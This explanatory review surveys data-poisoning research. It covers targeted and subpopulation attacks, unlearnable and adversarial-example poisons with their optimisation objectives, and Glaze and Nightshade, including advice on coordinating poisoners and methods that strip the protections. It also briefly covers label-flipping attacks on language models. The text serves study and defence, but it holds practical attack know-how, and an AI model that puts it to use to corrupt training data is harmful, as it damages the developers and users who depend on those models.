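Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) had already noticed in *MetaPoison* how much victims differ. To approximate the nested poisoning problem, their attack simulates two training steps on each of 24 partly trained networks, then adjusts the poisons so that those steps bring the networks closer to misclassifying the victim.

They tried every pair of victim class and poison class in CIFAR-10, with five victims per pair and two networks per victim. Trucks were the hardest to attack and frogs the easiest. In another test, they used poisoned frogs against 20 planes, and the success rate varied greatly from plane to plane. They concluded that the particular victim image matters more than the pair of classes. The comparison is informal, but if anything it understates how much the image matters, because each pair's rate comes from only five victims and some of the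 apparent difference between pairs is therefore a difference between images.

Xu and colleagues' results for planes agree with this. Success rates differed by 47 points between consistent and inconsistent images, and by 17 points between the hardest and easiest wrong classes. However, the 47-point gap compares the extremes among 1,000 planes, so typical images would differ less. Averaging over images may also hide part of the class effect. If one ship is easy to pass off as a plane and another as a truck, the two classes can have the same average success rate even though the choice of class matters a great deal for each ship.

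The two studies differ on which classes are safest. Huang and colleagues found trucks the hardest to attack, but in the newer experiment, attacks on trucks succeeded 80% of the time even with the hardest wrong class. A developer can't rely on a fixed list of safe classes if the ranking changes with the attack and the training method.

### Groups of inputs

Some poisoners want to change the predictions for a whole group, such as all online comments that mention a certain religion. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced this as a separate kind of attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). It needs no trigger in the test inputs, and the attacker doesn't have to know any of those inputs in advance.

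Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many poisoned training points it takes to make a linear classifier misclassify at least half of a group. They tested more than 12,000 groups in artificial two-dimensional data. Most groups were easy to attack when the classes overlapped, but difficulty varied much more between groups when the classes were well separated. In one well-separated data set, the easiest group required poisoned points amounting to just over 5% of the clean data, and the hardest required almost 36%.

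The attacker first chooses a classifier that makes the desired mistakes, then adds poisons that steer training toward it. Like the choice of a target vector, the choice of classifier greatly affects how many poisons are needed. For one group, it took 87 poisons to steer training toward a classifier that fitted the clean data well and 647 to steer it toward one that fitted the data badly.

The best predictor of a group's difficulty was the smallest loss in fit, which is how much worse a classifier with the desired mistakes fits the clean data than the ordinary classifier does. If the boundary can move across the group without crossing many other examples, the loss in fit is small and the group is easier to poison. If the group sits among other examples with the same label, moving the boundary misclassifies those too, and the attacker needs more poisons to outweigh them. The group's size and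 the clean classifier's accuracy on it did not predict much by themselves. Similarly, the finished network's confidence did not predict difficulty for single planes.

Rose and colleagues found the same pattern in US census data, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Two of their groups were women in clerical jobs, differing only in whether the census listed them as "unmarried" or "not in family". The groups were of similar size, and the clean classifier was right about everyone in both. Yet attacking the "unmarried" group took poisons amounting to 2% of the training data, while attacking the "not in family" group took 7%. This difference would be hard to guess from the descriptions.

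Neural networks may behave differently from linear classifiers. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped the labels of training examples from chosen groups and found that this generally harmed larger networks more. When they flipped two thirds of the labels in a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy on that group, and a medium-sized one lost 82. The researchers attribute this to the larger networks' capacity to memorise rare groups separately from the rest of the data.

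Gupta and colleagues also found that larger groups were easier to poison and that the smallest were hardly affected, whereas Rose and colleagues found no strong link with size. Gupta and colleagues flip a fixed fraction of each group's labels, so a group of 5,541 comments receives almost 18 times as many poisons as a group of 314. Rose and colleagues instead count how many poisons each group requires. A large group could therefore look easy to poison in one study but not the other.

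### What attackers and defenders can do with a ranking

An attacker who can choose her target image is more likely to succeed with one that networks learn inconsistently (low EPA). In a test on ten low-EPA images from CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues reached a success rate of 70% with a poison share of 0.1% (50 pictures). On ten high-EPA images, the success rate was 63.8% with a share of 1% and 72.5% with a share of 5% (2,500 pictures). If an attacker has to target a particular high-EPA image, more poisons may not help her much, and she may do better to choose another wrong class.

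Xu and colleagues concede that their measures could help attackers, but argue that an attacker could already find easy victims by trying many attacks. They recommend that defenders compute the same ranking and give the most vulnerable inputs extra protection, such as checking them by hand or comparing several networks' answers.

Such a ranking is useful for setting priorities, but not for declaring an input safe. Almost half of the attacks succeeded even against the 50 most consistent planes. If only images with an EPA very close to 1 are hard to poison, the list of vulnerable inputs will also be long.

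A defender needs clean data for the ranking, too. If she computes DPS from networks that have already trained on poisons and the attack works, those networks may predict the wrong class for the victim in most epochs, which would give it a high score and make it look safe. She also needs the inputs themselves. To score pictures that arrive after deployment, she would have to keep copies of the networks from throughout training and run each new picture through them.

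Certified defences avoid some of these problems by giving a guarantee for each input. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Wang and colleagues discuss, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each and has the networks vote. Each added poison enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 80 of 100 networks vote "frog" and 15 vote "ship", an attacker who adds 32 poisons can at most narrow the vote to 48 against 47, and the answer is still "frog". The margin shows how many added poisons a particular input can withstand, even if the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

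### Reading an average success rate

Two attacks can have the same average success rate of 79% and pose different threats. One might succeed every time on 79% of victims and never on the rest, while the other succeeds 79% of the time on each victim. An attacker who can predict which victims are easy would almost certainly succeed with the first attack, but choosing the victim wouldn't help her with the second. The results for planes are closer to the first pattern.

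Geiping and colleagues noted this variation in 2020, calling poisoning "volatile". Testing every combination of victim and wrong class would have taken too much computation, and the few fixed class pairs used in earlier papers could misrepresent the overall success rate. Geiping's team therefore drew ten victims and class pairs at random, averaged the results, and encouraged others to draw new and larger samples. Schwarzschild and colleagues used 100 random trials in their benchmark, but *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) again used ten. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which tests a defence, uses the same 20 random trials in all its experiments.

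Ten victims are too few to estimate an average success rate precisely. If success rates vary between victims with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, roughly what Xu and colleagues found for planes, an average over ten victims has a standard error of about 11 points. Two equally good attacks could easily differ by 15 points when tested on different victims. Using the same victims for both, as Geiping and colleagues did, makes the comparison fairer but leaves the overall success rate just as uncertain.

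Xu and colleagues propose that researchers report success on the hardest images instead, because security guarantees concern the worst case. But a defender's worst case is the image that is easiest to poison, so a defence tested only on the images that are hardest for the attacker would look better than it is. Results on hard images do show whether a new attack can do something that older ones couldn't. An attacker with one fixed victim needs the success rate for that input and wrong class, which neither kind of average provides.

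## Spoiling a whole data set: a fixed, a random or no wrong class

Someone who owns an entire data set can alter every picture in it and doesn't have to choose a victim input. She may want to let people view the pictures online but stop anyone from training a classifier on them. She alters them once, before publication, and can't control what a developer does with them afterwards. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) showed that she can use ordinary adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make an already trained network misclassify them. This is clean-label poisoning, so a picture of a dog that the network classifies as a cat is still labelled "dog" in the training set.

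### Away from the true class or toward another

The owner trains a stand-in classifier f on the clean pictures. Let L be its loss, y a picture's true class, and δ the change to the pixels, within the perturbation bound ε. She can push the picture away from its own class without naming another:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y)

Or she can choose a wrong class t, meaning the class that the stand-in should see in the altered picture:

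minimise L(f(x + δ), t)

The wrong class t can be the same for all pictures of one class, so that every picture of a dog moves toward "cat", for example, or it can be drawn at random for each picture.

Fowl and colleagues tried pushing pictures away from their class and pushing them toward a fixed wrong class, but did not try a randomly chosen wrong class. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested the fixed rule at about the same time in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. With changes to pixel values limited to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures classified 15.70% of clean test pictures correctly, down from 94.62%. Random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%.

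Pushing pictures away from their own class seems to require a more thorough search. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used 20 steps of projected gradient descent with the same bound, and the network still learned well. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), Fowl and colleagues found that the alterations spoil training if the search runs for 250 steps.

### Dogs with cat features

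A picture contains faint pixel patterns that people don't notice but that networks use to tell classes apart. A small alteration can replace these patterns while leaving the visible shapes intact.

Suppose a data set has three classes, and its owner pushes dogs toward "cat", cats toward "bird" and birds toward "dog". An altered dog then has a dog's shape, a cat's faint patterns and the label "dog". The network can fit this label using the shape, the patterns or both. If it relies mostly on the patterns, it learns to associate cat patterns with the label "dog".

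At test time, the network gets an unaltered image of a cat, with a cat's shape and patterns. Suppose the shape adds 1 point to the score for "cat" and the patterns add 3 to the score for "dog". The network then classifies the image as a dog. It likewise mistakes birds for cats and dogs for birds. The errors run opposite to the alterations, because the network mistakes cats for dogs when the owner has pushed dogs toward cats.

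Suppose she draws the wrong class at random, with 300 pictures in each class and all three classes equally likely. About 100 dogs, 100 cats and 100 birds end up with cat patterns. Cat patterns then don't help predict the label, so the network has to use the shapes, which always match the label. If the draw excludes the true class, cat patterns appear in pictures labelled "dog" and "bird" but never in those labelled "cat". The network can still learn a false association from this, but it is weaker than with a fixed wrong class because the patterns don't favour any single wrong answer.

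When the owner pushes pictures away without choosing a wrong class, each picture moves toward whichever class is easiest to reach. This probably works because the movement is fairly regular. If most dogs move toward "cat", the result is similar to using "cat" as the fixed wrong class for dogs.

### Evidence for this explanation

Fowl and colleagues also relabelled the altered pictures with the classes that the network assigned to them. These labels look wrong to a person, but a classifier trained on the relabelled pictures worked on clean ones. So the alterations contain real features of the other class, and the damage comes from pairing those features with the original labels.

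Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, compared five rules for choosing the wrong class. The developer in their experiments used adversarial training, which makes a network resist altered inputs. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly even after an attacker alters them. It was about 52% with clean training data.

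| Wrong class | Same for the whole class? | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random for each picture | no | failed to spoil training |
| Least likely for each picture | no | failed to spoil training |
| Most easily confused with each picture | no | failed to spoil training |
| Next class in the list | yes | fell to 30–35% |
| Classes swapped in pairs | yes | fell to 30–35% |

The rules that worked give each class its own wrong class and use it for all of that class's pictures. Similarity between the classes doesn't seem to matter much, since both the nearest and the farthest class failed when chosen separately for each picture. However, the test used an unusually loose bound of 32 and didn't include ordinary training, where random draws might do somewhat better or worse.

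Tao and colleagues offer a small mathematical model in which one can calculate the damage. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature with mean y and d weak features with mean ηy, all with a standard deviation of 1. The owner can shift each feature by up to 2η. She can therefore reverse the weak features, giving them a mean of −ηy as if they belonged to the other class, or strengthen them to 3ηy. If μ lists the feature means of class 1 in the clean data and μ̂ those in the altered data, the best classifier for the altered data has an accuracy on clean inputs of

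Φ( μ̂·μ / ‖μ̂‖ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With η = 0.01 and d = 20,000, the accuracy is 96% after training on clean data, 95% with strengthened features and 28% with reversed ones. The change to each feature is equally small in both cases, but only the reversal teaches the classifier something false.

Tao and colleagues found the same order in their experiment with CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 15.70% with the fixed wrong class, but only to 61.35% when they pushed each picture further into its own class.

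### Pictures that are too easy to learn from

Huang and colleagues start from the opposite idea. Their "unlearnable examples" contain changes that make the true label easier to predict, so the owner needs no wrong class. She solves

minimise over w and δ the average of L(f_w(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where w stands for the stand-in's weights. The software trains the stand-in for a few steps, adjusts the pictures to reduce its loss, and repeats until it makes almost no errors. With a bound of 8, a ResNet-18 trained on the result got 19.93% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right, instead of 94.77%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 60.42% to 12.20%.

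Huang and colleagues explain this by the small loss. A picture that the network already classifies correctly produces hardly any gradient, so the network learns almost nothing from it. But their tests also support another explanation, that the changes act as shortcuts. Adding different random noise to each picture had little effect, but when they added the same noise to every picture in a class, the network learned to recognise the noise instead of the objects. The noise did not resemble any other class, but it reliably predicted the label. Tao and colleagues reduced accuracy to 10.12% this way, without using a stand-in.

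The shortcut explanation also fits the weaker result of 61.35%. Tao and colleagues used a fully trained classifier to push pictures into their own class, which reinforces features that real dogs and cats have. Huang and colleagues alternated between changing the pictures and briefly training a stand-in model, so the changes can form a pattern that clean pictures lack.

A developer may not notice either kind of poison if she tests on pictures from the same source, because those contain the same false clues. With one of the poisons by Wang and colleagues, ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but only 13.1% on clean test pictures. A clean test set would reveal the problem and sometimes a partial remedy. When all pictures in a class shared the same random noise, Huang and colleagues found that the network was still useful around the 15th pass through the data, so a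 developer could stop training then.

All these methods assume that the developer uses the owner's classes. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) points out that the developer may label a picture "animal" instead of "cat", and reports that poisons made for one set of labels failed with another. It therefore goes back to choosing targets in embedding space. Its method embeds the pictures with a network such as CLIP, groups them with k-means, and computes one pattern per group that moves the group's embeddings toward the centre of a wrong group. The pictures in a group again share a target, but that target doesn't depend on anyone's labels.

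### Adversarial training as a defence

In adversarial training, the developer first alters each training picture so as to increase the loss, then trains on the altered version. If x′ is a picture from the poisoned data set, she looks for weights w that

minimise the average of max L(f_w(x′ + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Adversarial training helps because the developer's search for the worst-case picture also covers the owner's clean one. If the owner changed a pixel from 120 to 128, a search with a bound of 8 covers everything from 120 to 136, so the worst loss in that range can't be lower than the loss on the clean picture. Tao and colleagues prove that, in general, the adversarial loss on the poisoned data is an upper limit on the ordinary loss on the clean data, provided the developer's bound is at least as large as the owner's. In their small model, the best robust classifier for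 reversed features ignores all the weak ones, and its accuracy is 84% however many there are.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8 on both sides.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Pushed toward a fixed wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| The same, with one shared pattern per class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
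| Pushed further into the true class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

The defence recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the developer's model still ends up 8 to 10 points below what ordinary training on clean data would achieve. Training also takes more computation, since every step includes a search for the worst alteration. The poisoning therefore makes the pictures somewhat less useful for training, rather than useless as their owner hoped.

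The developer can reduce the loss of accuracy by searching within a smaller bound. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for several bounds.

| Developer's bound | Clean data | Unlearnable examples | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% |
| 2 | 91.95% | 52.81% | 22.48% |
| 4 | 89.77% | 84.29% | 88.14% |
| 6 | 87.54% | 85.42% | 85.48% |
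| 8 | 85.10% | 84.57% | 82.70% |

Adversarial examples do more damage at a bound of 2, but at 4 the developer loses less than 2 points compared with clean data. She doesn't know the owner's bound, but she can try several if she has some clean pictures to test on.

### Poisons built to survive it

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) includes adversarial training in the calculation, so that the loss stays low even after the developer's search. Wang and colleagues take a similar approach with a fixed wrong class, repeatedly training the stand-in to assign that class to the altered pictures. After adversarial training on their poison, a network classified 56.52% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 85.14% without poison, and its robust accuracy was 0.57%. But their bound of 32 was four times the usual one. The guarantee of Tao and colleagues doesn't cover a developer who searches within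 a smaller bound than the owner's.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that later poisons have similar limits. Robust unlearnable examples work only if the developer's bound is less than half the owner's. Another method, EntF, moves pictures away from the centre of their class in embedding space or toward the centre of the nearest other class, so that the classes overlap. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) presents it as a challenge to the belief that adversarial training is safe when the two bounds are equal. EntF does little against ordinary training or small bounds, so an owner would have to guess the developer's method. In one test with adversarial training, the 2026 paper's own poison held accuracy to 45.55%, a real improvement but still far above random guessing.

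Earlier poisons also lose much of their effect when the developer uses a different learning method from the one the owner planned for, as Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) found in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*. The 2025 survey describes a finding that small changes to a spoiled classifier's weights can restore its performance. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as another weakness, plausibly because a network that already recognises dogs relies less on a shortcut. Neither side has settled the matter. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* proposed a sturdier poison in May 2026, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* proposed a new defence in October.

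### When some of the pictures are clean

*Unlearnable Clusters* assumes that every picture is altered, on the grounds that a platform with a reliable tool would have no reason to leave any out. But a developer can collect pictures from several platforms. If 80% of her 50,000 pictures are altered, she still has 10,000 clean ones, even if she can't tell which they are.

Clean pictures also weaken the false link between patterns and labels. In the three-class example, if 80 of the 100 pictures in each class are altered, cat patterns appear on 80 altered dogs and 20 clean cats. The patterns therefore match the label "dog" only 80% of the time, while a cat's shape always matches the label "cat". A network that relied on the patterns alone would misclassify a fifth of its training pictures, so training pushes it to use shapes too. Tao and colleagues found that accuracy after ordinary training rose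 as they added clean examples to SVHN, a collection of house-number photos. They recommend combining clean data with adversarial training. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) proposes an attack specifically for partly altered data.

The share of altered pictures in the whole data set matters less to someone who wants to protect only one class, such as pictures of her own face. If she alters every picture in that class, the network gets no clean examples of it, however many it has of the others, and Fawkes depends on this.

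## Glaze and Nightshade: choosing a false style or concept

Kim Van Deun found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect the photos of herself on her website. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, she emailed the University of Chicago laboratory behind the tool to ask whether it could also protect her art. Fawkes did little to protect art, so the laboratory built a new tool, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Glaze*. It protects artists against forgers who train a public image generator further on as few as 20 of an artist's pictures, then use it to make new pictures in her style. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

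The system under attack here generates pictures instead of assigning them names or classes. During training, an image encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and a second network learns to predict that embedding from the picture's caption. When a user types a prompt, the second network predicts an embedding for it, and a decoder turns that embedding into a new picture.

### Why a face cloak fails on a painting

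A face recognition network's embeddings mainly represent who is in the photo. An image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from an embedding, so its embeddings also represent objects, their positions, colours and style. If the software moves a landscape's embedding toward that of somebody else's portrait, as Fawkes would, it uses much of the permitted change to make the landscape more like a face.

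Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for content and one for style, and the perturbation bound let a picture's embedding move at most 5 units. The artist's landscape is at (0, 0) and another artist's portrait is at (8, 6), 10 units away. Moving the landscape toward the portrait gets it halfway, to (4, 3), so its style changes by only 3. If the target were the same landscape in the other artist's style, at (0, 6), the style would change by 5.

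Real embeddings have no separate number for style, and nobody has a mathematical definition of it. Glaze gets around this by having a generator repaint the artist's picture x in a false style T. With Ω(x, T) as the repainted copy and f as the image encoder, the software solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(Ω(x, T))‖², subject to LPIPS(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

LPIPS, which LowKey also uses, measures visible difference, and ε is normally 0.05. The original and the copy show the same scene, so their embeddings differ mostly in style.

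Shan and colleagues tested whether this step was necessary by adapting Fawkes to the same encoder and bound, with a random picture by another artist as the target. Only 41% of the artists who judged the results considered the protection successful, compared with more than 93% for Glaze. LowKey, which has no target, did worse than Fawkes.

### Which style to borrow

Glaze chooses T from a public collection of paintings. For each candidate style, it averages the embeddings of a few pictures to get a centre, and does the same for the artist's work. It then ranks the candidates by how far their centres are from the artist's, keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and draws one at random. The experiments used 1,119 candidates, so the draw was among about 280 styles.

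A false style close to the artist's own wouldn't give much protection. Shan and colleagues point out that Impressionism and Fauvism often look similar to an untrained eye, so a generator that learned one instead of the other may still produce a passable forgery.

The Glaze paper gives no reason for leaving out the farthest quarter of candidate styles. One possible reason is that, as with Fawkes, a more distant target may not move the embedding any further. It may also be hard for a generator to repaint a picture in a very remote style without changing what it shows, in which case part of the alteration would go into content rather than style. Fawkes does pick its farthest candidate, but a face classifier never has to show what the target identity looks like, whereas Glaze's false style appears in the forged pictures.

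A false style can protect an artist even if it only partly appears in the generator's pictures. Any shift in what a generator learns changes its pictures at least a little, whereas a face classifier keeps giving the right name until an embedding crosses a boundary. Shan and colleagues expect even a small shift to produce an incoherent blend, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes, which would be of little use to a forger.

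Glaze advises artists to use the same false style for all their work. Shifts toward different styles could partly cancel each other out, as shifts toward randomly chosen wrong classes do.

### The artist survey and the mimicry tests

Shan and colleagues evaluated Glaze mainly by surveying artists. They recruited 1,156 participants through professional networks for their first survey, and 151 people took part in a longer follow-up. Almost all the artists (97%) expected image generators to reduce some artists' job security. More than 92% were willing to post pictures altered at the normal bound of 0.05, and almost a third would have accepted a bound of 0.2, at which the changes are clearly visible.

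The mimicry tests used private pictures from four working artists and pictures by 195 historical painters. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion, a public generator, on each artist's pictures, with the artist's name in every caption, then used that name to prompt it for new pictures. Participants compared forged and genuine pictures for 13 of the artists. The table shows how many rated the protection "successful" or "very successful".

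| Situation | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| No cloaks | 4.6% |
| All pictures cloaked | 93.3% |
| Cloaks computed on a different encoder | over 90% |
| Only a quarter of the pictures cloaked | 87.2% |
| scenario.gg, a commercial service, with the four working artists | 92.5% |
| The forger tries to clean the pictures | over 85% |
| The forger retrains the encoder to ignore cloaks | over 88% |

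Cloaking a quarter of the pictures works surprisingly well, given how few clean photos it took to undo Fawkes. A classifier can keep a person's real and false positions separate under one name, but a generator that has learned both styles may mix them, and even the mixture looks wrong.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because the score depends on the forger's technique as well as on the cloak. Retraining the encoder weakened the cloaks, but it also made the forged pictures worse, and artists counted poor pictures as successful protection. That makes sense, because a bad forgery won't attract the artist's customers. But someone who found a way to weaken the cloak without spoiling the picture could get a very different score.

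### Nightshade: a dog that embeds like a cat

Glaze helps protect an artist from someone who sets out to copy her, but it does less to discourage companies from training on everyone's pictures without permission. Ben Zhao, who heads the laboratory, told Document Journal (2023) that "Glaze is a band-aid". He and his colleagues intended Nightshade to damage the generators themselves. According to VentureBeat, they hoped to make unlicensed training data so costly that companies would prefer to pay for licences.

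Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Nightshade*, presented at a security conference in 2024. A poisoner starts with a picture of a dog and a caption that clearly describes a dog. She uses a generator to make a plain, typical picture of a cat, then alters the dog picture so that its embedding moves toward the cat's. People still see a dog, and the caption is still correct, so this is clean-label poisoning. But a generator that trains on the picture learns to connect the word "dog" with an embedding close to a cat's.

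Earlier attacks typically needed a poison share of almost 20%, which would be impractical against a model that trains on billions of pictures. But Shan and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of those pictures, generally some thousands, concern any particular concept. For an attack on the concept "dog", the ratio of poisoned to clean dog pictures therefore matters much more than the poison share of the whole data set, and the same is true of decoys in a face lookup.

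### Why the poisoners have to agree

Shan and colleagues want the second concept to be unrelated to the first and the same in every poisoned picture. An unrelated concept makes the generator's error larger, so each poisoned picture produces a larger gradient. Using the same concept every time makes the gradients point in a similar direction, so they add up. For the same reason, when the second concept is cats, the method aims at typical generated cats instead of a varied collection of real ones.

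Suppose each of 100 poisons contributes a gradient of length 1. If all the gradients point the same way, their sum has length 100. If each is at a right angle to all the others, the sum has length only √100 = 10. So 100 poisoners who each choose a different second concept could have about as much influence as ten who all choose the same one.

The actual loss would probably be smaller, because even poisoners who disagree all move "dog" away from real dogs. The generator might then draw dogs badly without drawing any other particular thing instead. Shan and colleagues suggest that poisoners coordinate, but they never tested a group with different second concepts, so the effect of disagreement is known only in theory.

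Nightshade's pairs include hats moved toward cakes and handbags moved toward toasters. It also pairs dogs with cats, which are fairly similar, so the requirement that paired concepts be unrelated doesn't seem very strict.

Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL, a newer version of the generator, produced for a given prompt. With 50 poisoned pictures of dogs, the dogs it generated began to look deformed, and with 300 they looked like cats. However, Shan and colleagues tested only models that they had trained themselves or updated with new pictures. A hundred poisoned pictures may have more effect in an update than in a full training run, where they are mixed with every clean picture of a dog in the data set.

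### How the damage spreads

The caption "dog" is close to "puppy" and "husky" in the embedding space for text, and a generator produces similar pictures for similar captions. Poisoning "dog" therefore also damaged pictures of puppies, huskies and wolves. In another test, poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for dragons and for the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, although neither prompt contains those words. The effect weakened with distance in the embedding space, and pictures of unrelated concepts hardly changed.

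This spread makes it harder for a company to repair a model by filtering out captions that contain one word. It probably also means that poisoners need to coordinate their targets for related words. If one group moved "dog" toward "cat" while another moved "puppy" toward "toaster", they would interfere with each other.

Groups that attack unrelated concepts don't have to agree with each other, but everyone poisoning the same concept has to use the same false concept. When Shan and colleagues poisoned about 250 concepts in one model, each with its own false concept, the model produced poor pictures for prompts of every kind, not only those involving the poisoned concepts.

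### Hiding one artist or building up damage

An artist who uses Glaze can choose a false style, such as Cubism or anime, without coordinating with other artists. A forger who copies her style trains a model on her pictures, so other artists' choices don't affect her protection. The false style needs to be far enough from her own to ruin the forgery, and she needs to use it consistently.

A single picture altered with Nightshade has almost no effect. The benefit comes from other people's pictures with the same kind of caption and the same second concept, and it goes to everyone whose work the company might otherwise take. Like FoggySight's protectors, the poisoner gets little in return for her own work. She has a further reason to leave the work to others, because she benefits from their poisons whether or not she posts any.

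Glaze can poison a general concept, but not efficiently. Shan and colleagues needed 800 pictures when they used it for Nightshade's purpose. This is plausible because Glaze is designed to change only the style in a picture's embedding and leave the content alone as far as possible, while Nightshade can use the whole permitted alteration to change what the embedding represents.

Neither tool affects pictures that a company already has. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), Shan confirmed that Nightshade works only if someone treats a picture before posting it and a company then scrapes it.

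### How Glaze held up in an outside test

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools on five historical and five contemporary artists. They trained Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures per artist and compared its output with output from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. For each pair of pictures, five paid raters chose the one with the better quality or the closer match to the artist's style. Raters would choose the picture from the model trained on protected art 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

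For Glaze, the figure was 30% even when the researchers didn't try to get around the cloak. The results in the Glaze paper would amount to at most 10% on this test. Hönig and colleagues attributed the difference to small changes in the training set-up, which they hadn't designed to defeat Glaze. A forger can use any set-up, so a cloak that works with only one of them gives little protection.

They then applied general-purpose image-processing methods to the pictures before training. The best of these raised the figure for Glaze to 40% for the median artist. Shan and colleagues had found that Glaze withstood a similar method, but a small modification made that method far more effective. To do this, the forger needs only a service that lets him train the generator on his own pictures, not access to its internals.

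The 2024 paper goes further and calls the best forgeries indistinguishable from those based on unprotected art. For each picture, however, the forger tries four methods and keeps the result that raters like best, while the generator trained on unprotected art gets one attempt. If all five pictures were equally good and raters agreed on a ranking, the best of the four would beat the fifth 80% of the time, so a score of around 50% could still mean that Glaze gave some protection. A forger can try four methods, but he could also make four attempts with unprotected art, so the figure of 40% for a single method is the fairer measure. It shows that Glaze had lost most, but not all, of its effect.

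The raters were members of the public because most of the professional artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might have noticed differences that the raters missed, but the people who buy art are often not artists either. Success also varied considerably from artist to artist, and Glaze gives users no way to check how well it protects their own work.

Before publication, Hönig and colleagues informed Glaze's makers, who responded with Glaze 2.1. The Glaze Project's page *Glaze and Nightshade* describes this version as including "changes to resist a new attack". According to Hönig and colleagues, it protects against the specific methods they had used, whereas version 2.0 did not. But artists can't update pictures that a forger has already downloaded, a problem Fawkes users share. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a future countermeasure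 might defeat their cloaks, and presented the tool as a stopgap until laws and regulations catch up.

### Detecting and stripping the alterations

Anyone can use these tools to produce as many altered pictures as they like. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such pictures to train a system that learns what the alterations have in common, so that it can recognise an altered picture and remove the alteration. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it successfully removed Nightshade's alterations, and that one trained model can recognise the work of several protection tools.

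That last result suggests that choosing a different style or concept wouldn't do much to prevent detection. Poisoners can choose among thousands of second concepts, but they all use the same software, and its alterations seem to share enough features to be detectable whatever the target.

Detection alone doesn't necessarily harm an artist. If a company discards every picture it recognises as poisoned, it no longer trains on her work, which may be all she wanted. But if the detector is cheap to run, detection defeats the broader aim of making unlicensed data expensive. Removing the poison is worse for her, because the company can then train on the picture as if she had never altered it. In a University of Cambridge article, Foerster concludes that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their work used without their consent. She and her colleagues share their code only on request,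 and only for research.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) concludes that a forger no longer needs a specialised system like LightShed.

### How widely people use the tools

Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its release, according to Shan and colleagues. VentureBeat put the number at 2.2 million in January 2024, when Nightshade came out. The project page for LightShed gives a combined figure of 8.8 million for the two tools, citing an April 2025 Forbes article, but the makers' home page gives no download count to confirm it. The Glaze Project has also run a free, invitation-only web version of Glaze since August 2023.

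Downloads are a poor measure of how many altered pictures are online. Someone who installs each new version counts several times, and someone who tries the program once and never posts the result counts as much as an artist who treats her whole portfolio. To estimate Nightshade's effect, one would need to know how many altered pictures are online, how many of them share a concept, whether they move it in the same direction, and how many a company removes before training.

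The effect on commercial generators is much less certain than the laboratory results. Glaze did well on scenario.gg in 2023, but that service trained on pictures the researchers had uploaded themselves. In the Nightshade tests, the researchers decided how many poisoned pictures went into the training data and aimed them all at the same concept. Neither experiment shows what happens when a company scrapes pictures by thousands of artists who have never agreed on a target.
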